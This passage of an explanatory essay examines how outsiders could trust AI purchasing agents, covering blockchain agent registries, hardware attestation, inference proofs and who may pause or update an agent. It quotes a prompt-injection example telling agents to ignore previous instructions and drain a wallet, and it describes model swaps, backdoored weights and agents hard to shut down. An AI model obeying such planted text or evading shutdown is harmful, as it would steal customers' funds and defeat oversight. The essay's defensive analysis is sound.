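Even if Clerk held its own keys in this way, the mill would still need to find out how to reach Clerk and whether it had paid other suppliers. *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a common format for public records of this information on Ethereum. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, defines three registries, each of which is a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain).

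| Registry | What it records | Who controls an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it | The token's owner, who can edit the file or transfer the token |
| Reputation | Clients' scores, with optional details of the job | The client who gave the score |
| Validation | Requests to check a piece of work, and answers from 0 to 100 | The agent's owner or operator, who chooses the validator, and the validator, who answers |

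None of these entries ties the agent to a particular program. If Clerk earned 200 good ratings, Alder could sell the token, and the buyer could point it at a different program and keep the ratings. Ethereum acknowledges that the registries cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities are "functional and non-malicious", and leaves this to ratings, validators and hardware attestation. The validator can be a smart contract that checks a proof, but De Rossi and colleagues also allow a single trusted agent. The mill would have to check who validated Clerk's work before treating the result as trustless.

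ERC-8004's identity and reputation contracts have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, though *AgentValve* (2026) still called ERC-8004 a proposed standard in October. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a companion standard now marked final, adds checks on a registered agent's token, media, contract code, website and wallet, but not on its model.

Most agent registrations don't lead to a working agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one live service. By early December, *Where anyone was rated*, a running count by the data company ASPERN, showed about 2.36 million registrations. On 2 December, ASPERN tried to contact 2,520 servers that host agents, and 369 responded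 successfully.

The ratings are easy to fake. Submitting one costs about five cents on Ethereum and less than one cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. When they removed those reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base had none left. *AgentValve* notes that over 98% of ratings included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. In later figures from ASPERN, ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater.

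The Validation Registry might provide stronger evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three blockchains.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the registry gives an agent a lasting number but does not reveal who is behind it. A cheat can abandon a bad number and register again. One remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. If cheating gains the agent g, and a judge detects it with probability q and takes a deposit of D, then cheating doesn't pay when:

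g < q × D

For an order of €380 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed €1,520, and the mill would also have to trust the judge.

### Weights computed from a key

An ERC-8004 token can outlast any number of changes to the agent behind it. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tries to rule out such a swap by computing an agent's neural network from its signing key. He calls the result cryptographic individuality. Write sk for the signing key and W for the weights:

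W = HKDF(sk, label)

HKDF is a standard function that stretches a key into as many random-looking bytes as a program needs. The same key always gives the same weights. When the agent registers on the Solana blockchain, it publishes its public key, a hash of the weights, W, and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets others verify that the public key and the weights come from the same signing key without revealing that key.

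After that, each step the agent takes needs a new proof and signature. The proof shows that weights with the registered hash turned the previous state into the new one. A smart contract checks the proof, the signature and the previous state before recording the step. In Suzuki's tests, the contract rejected a step made with different weights. If someone runs two copies with the same key, both can submit a next step, but the contract accepts only the first to arrive. The agent so has a single public history, though nobody can tell from it which copy submitted each step.

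The network has 416 weights, compared with billions in a language model. It ran for 2.36 days on a test version of Solana, where the currency has no value, and its operator had to restart it twice.

Weights computed from a random key are random, which is a more basic obstacle than size. Language models are useful because training has adjusted their weights, so this method cannot produce an agent like Clerk. Suzuki describes an extension that changes the weights in discrete steps, but leaves gradual learning to future work.

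The signing key also sits on one ordinary computer. Suzuki's design ties the weights to this key, but the operator has it and, as Suzuki acknowledges, can halt or seize the agent. TEE_HEE protected its passwords from the operator but did not check the model.

### What an outsider still has to trust

A better-protected Clerk would combine the two approaches. Its key, program and weights would all be in a confidential virtual machine, its source code would be public, and Alder could not log in. The mill would check the attestation before accepting an order. The table lists what the mill would still rely on.

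| What the mill relies on | What could go wrong | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's root key | Whoever has it can attest to any software on any computer | A second attestation from another company's hardware |
| The machine's custodian | They could switch Clerk off or extract its key with an interposer | Inspections, and a list of known machines |
| The build | A compromised build tool could add code that is not in the source | Independent rebuilds that give the same hash |
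| Whoever can approve updates | They could install a version that hands over the key | Several approvers, and public notice before each update |
| The model's supplier | They could train hidden behaviour into the weights | Tests by outsiders, who may not find the trigger |
| The sources Clerk reads | A web page could contain a false price or hidden instructions | Signed data, and limits on what Clerk may do |
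| The mill's own verifier | A bug could make it accept a false report | A second verifier that different people wrote |

A signature can show where data came from, but not whether the data is correct. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre, announced its launch in November 2026 with a £2.4 million government grant. It wants AI agents to be able to check each other's claims about the physical world. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier's agent telling a manufacturer's agent that the supplier's carbon footprint is low, when the records behind the claim are confidential. The centre plans to bind such data to its sources and then prove facts about it without disclosing it. Even then, a signed reading from an emissions meter could be misleading if someone had installed the meter in the wrong chimney.

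### Does attestation only move trust?

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks. The table supports this, and moving trust does not always reduce the risk. Suppose the mill thinks there is a 5% chance that Alder would cheat. Attestation replaces Alder with the seven dependencies in the table, and suppose each has an independent 1% chance of failing. If any one failure is enough to deceive the mill, the risk is:

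1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.068, or 6.8%.

The mill would be slightly worse off than if it had simply trusted Alder.

Defenders of attestation can reply that spreading trust over several independent parties reduces risk, which is true if an attacker has to defeat several of them at once. It gives no such protection if any one of them can break the system alone. If each of the seven dependencies had an independent backup, and both had to fail, the risk at each point would be 0.01², and the total would be about 0.07%. Apple's requirement for two roots of trust from different companies works this way, as does a rule that three laboratories must rebuild a program and get the same hash.

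Some of the dependencies are hard to duplicate, because a machine has one custodian at a time and a set of weights has one trainer. The mill could have a second agent with a different model check large orders, but if both models read the same poisoned web page, it might mislead both.

Motives matter as well as numbers. Alder could profit directly by altering Clerk, while Intel has little to gain from a flour order and a lot to lose if customers caught it forging a report. But Intel's key also protects many other systems, so a thief has much more reason to steal it than to steal Alder's. On balance, attestation helps most when the operator has the strongest reason of any party to cheat and no physical access to the machine. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly concludes that the purpose of registries is not to make trust unnecessary.

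### The same code can behave differently

Even if all seven dependencies in the table held, apart from the sources Clerk reads, the mill would know only which program was running. An agent's output depends on more than that:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here F is the program, W the weights, x everything the agent has read, r the random numbers it uses to choose words, and y the output. Attestation can establish which F and W are running, but other people supply much of x. So Clerk can order flour correctly on Monday and send it to a thief's warehouse on Tuesday with the same F and W, and the attestation would be accurate and identical on both days.

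Agents that read blockchains have a particular version of this problem. Merlini Ferrão, who runs agents registered under ERC-8004, points out that nobody can delete a malicious instruction from a permanent public record, so every agent that reads the record may encounter it. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, Merlini Ferrão (2026) proposes a filter that removes suspicious phrases and labels the rest as outside data. In the thread's example, a record contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and drain the wallet. The filter removes the word "ignore" but leaves "drain the wallet". Merlini Ferrão accepts that such filters are not a complete defence.

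The same draft recommends a public log with hashes of each input and reply, so outsiders can notice if an agent's declared settings change. An agent could still take actions that it doesn't log, even if its entries are correct.

Another approach is to monitor what the agent does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. The paper proposes comparing an agent's measured performance over time with what its declared model should achieve. This might expose a worse model, but it is poorly suited to catching rare failures. If Clerk misdirects one order in 1,000, its success rate is still 99.9%, even if that order is the largest.

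Attestation would detect Ramil and colleagues' model swap if it covered the weights, and ratings might detect an agent that often behaves badly. To guard against a single hijacked order, the mill and the bakery have to rely on limits such as a fixed delivery address or a person's approval.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a particular model produced a particular output. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a hash of them. The server then sends a proof with each reply, and anyone can check the proof without the weights. Faking a proof would require breaking the cryptography, so nobody has to trust a chip maker or guard the server against interposers.

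The verifier does much less work than the model did. Suppose a server claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B, the kind of calculation that makes up most of a language model. The verifier can pick a random vector v and check that:

A(Bv) = Cv

A wrong C will almost certainly fail the check. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications, while computing the product directly takes 125 billion. Proof systems for language models extend this idea so that the verifier needs only the commitments, and they also cover the model's other steps.

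*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) shows how to prove that a committed model produced a whole reply, including the choice of each word and the decision to stop. The calculation must give exactly the same result every time, so the server must run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which changes the model slightly. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

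Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works with a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The table's measurements for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB |
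| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds, for a sample of the calculation | 8 MB |

These systems prove different things, so their proving times are not directly comparable. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof. Sable checks the whole reply but does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Older methods on ordinary processors remain slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters.

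A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Clerk could easily afford that for a €380 order. A company that answers millions of questions a day would have to multiply its computing budget to prove every answer, so some researchers check only part of the work.

Song takes this approach in FlashProve-Next, which leaves the server's ordinary software unchanged and checks random pieces of the calculation afterwards. If at least half of the work is wrong, each check has at least a 50% chance of finding a wrong piece, so 105 checks all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheat could retry until the random choices happened to suit it, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts:

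2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

The chance of success is still negligible. But a provider that skips just under half the work can pass every time at the default setting. Lowering the limit to 10% takes six to seven times as many checks.

Most of the dependencies in the table remain even with inference proofs. The proofs don't show that the weights are free of hidden behaviour, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return to the model. A hijacked Clerk could prove that its model chose the thief's warehouse. The verifier's software can also have bugs. Anthropic's researchers used a proof checker to verify FlashProve's protocol but only tested the programs that implement it.

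A proof also cannot keep a key secret. If Alder has a copy of Clerk's signing key, it can sign an order that the model never produced and leave out the proof. Nous Research argues that exclusive control of an account is possible only with trusted hardware, because somebody has to store the password. For money on a blockchain, a smart contract might avoid this problem by holding the funds and releasing them only for an order with a valid proof, so there would be no spending key to steal. Suzuki's smart contract already checks a proof for each step, but that proof is about 1.5 kilobytes for a network of 416 weights. A proof of 18.8 or 141 megabytes is far too large for this, and Solberg is working on ways to compress it. The contract would also need a rule about who may write Clerk's prompts, because otherwise a thief could prompt the genuine model to order a payment and submit a valid proof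 of that order.

### The dilemma over updates

Suppose Clerk controls €50,000 and starts sending flour to the wrong warehouse. If nobody can change Clerk, Alder cannot correct the fault. Alder can ask the hosting company to switch the machine off, but if the only copy of the key is in that machine's memory, the money is lost too. If Alder can change Clerk, it can fix the fault, but it can also install a version that pays Alder the €50,000. An attestation made before the update does not protect the bakery against that.

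An agent that nobody can change can't replace its cryptography. Ethereum wallets normally use a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Suzuki's agent signs with Ed25519. Both belong to the family that Valsorda suspects of being weakened. A sealed agent can move its money to a stronger key only if its designers planned for this before launch. For Suzuki's agent, a new key would also produce new weights, which by his definition would make it a different agent.

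Developers can compromise by separating the power to stop an agent from the power to change it. Suppose Clerk has five trustees in different organisations, any two of whom can pause it and any four of whom can approve an update, which takes effect after seven days' public notice. If each trustee's key has an independent 5% chance of theft, a thief has about a 2.3% chance of gaining the power to pause Clerk, but only a 0.003% chance of gaining the power to replace it. During the seven days, customers can inspect the new version and withdraw their money if they object. The notice period would also delay an urgent fix, so the trustees would have to pause Clerk in the meantime, leaving the bakery without a purchasing agent. Customers still have to trust that four trustees will not conspire.

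The dilemma is worse for an agent meant to outlive its owner. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design, would run such an agent in trusted hardware that even its operator cannot access, and treats the owner's death as a transfer of authority over the agent's memory. The owner, the one person who could say what the agent was meant to do, could not then object if the new authority misused that power.

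Besides the seven-day release, TEE_HEE's developers had a simpler safeguard. Their agent ran on a single machine, and they noted that they could unplug it. An agent with copies on machines in several countries would be harder to stop, because its developers would have to persuade every host to switch it off.
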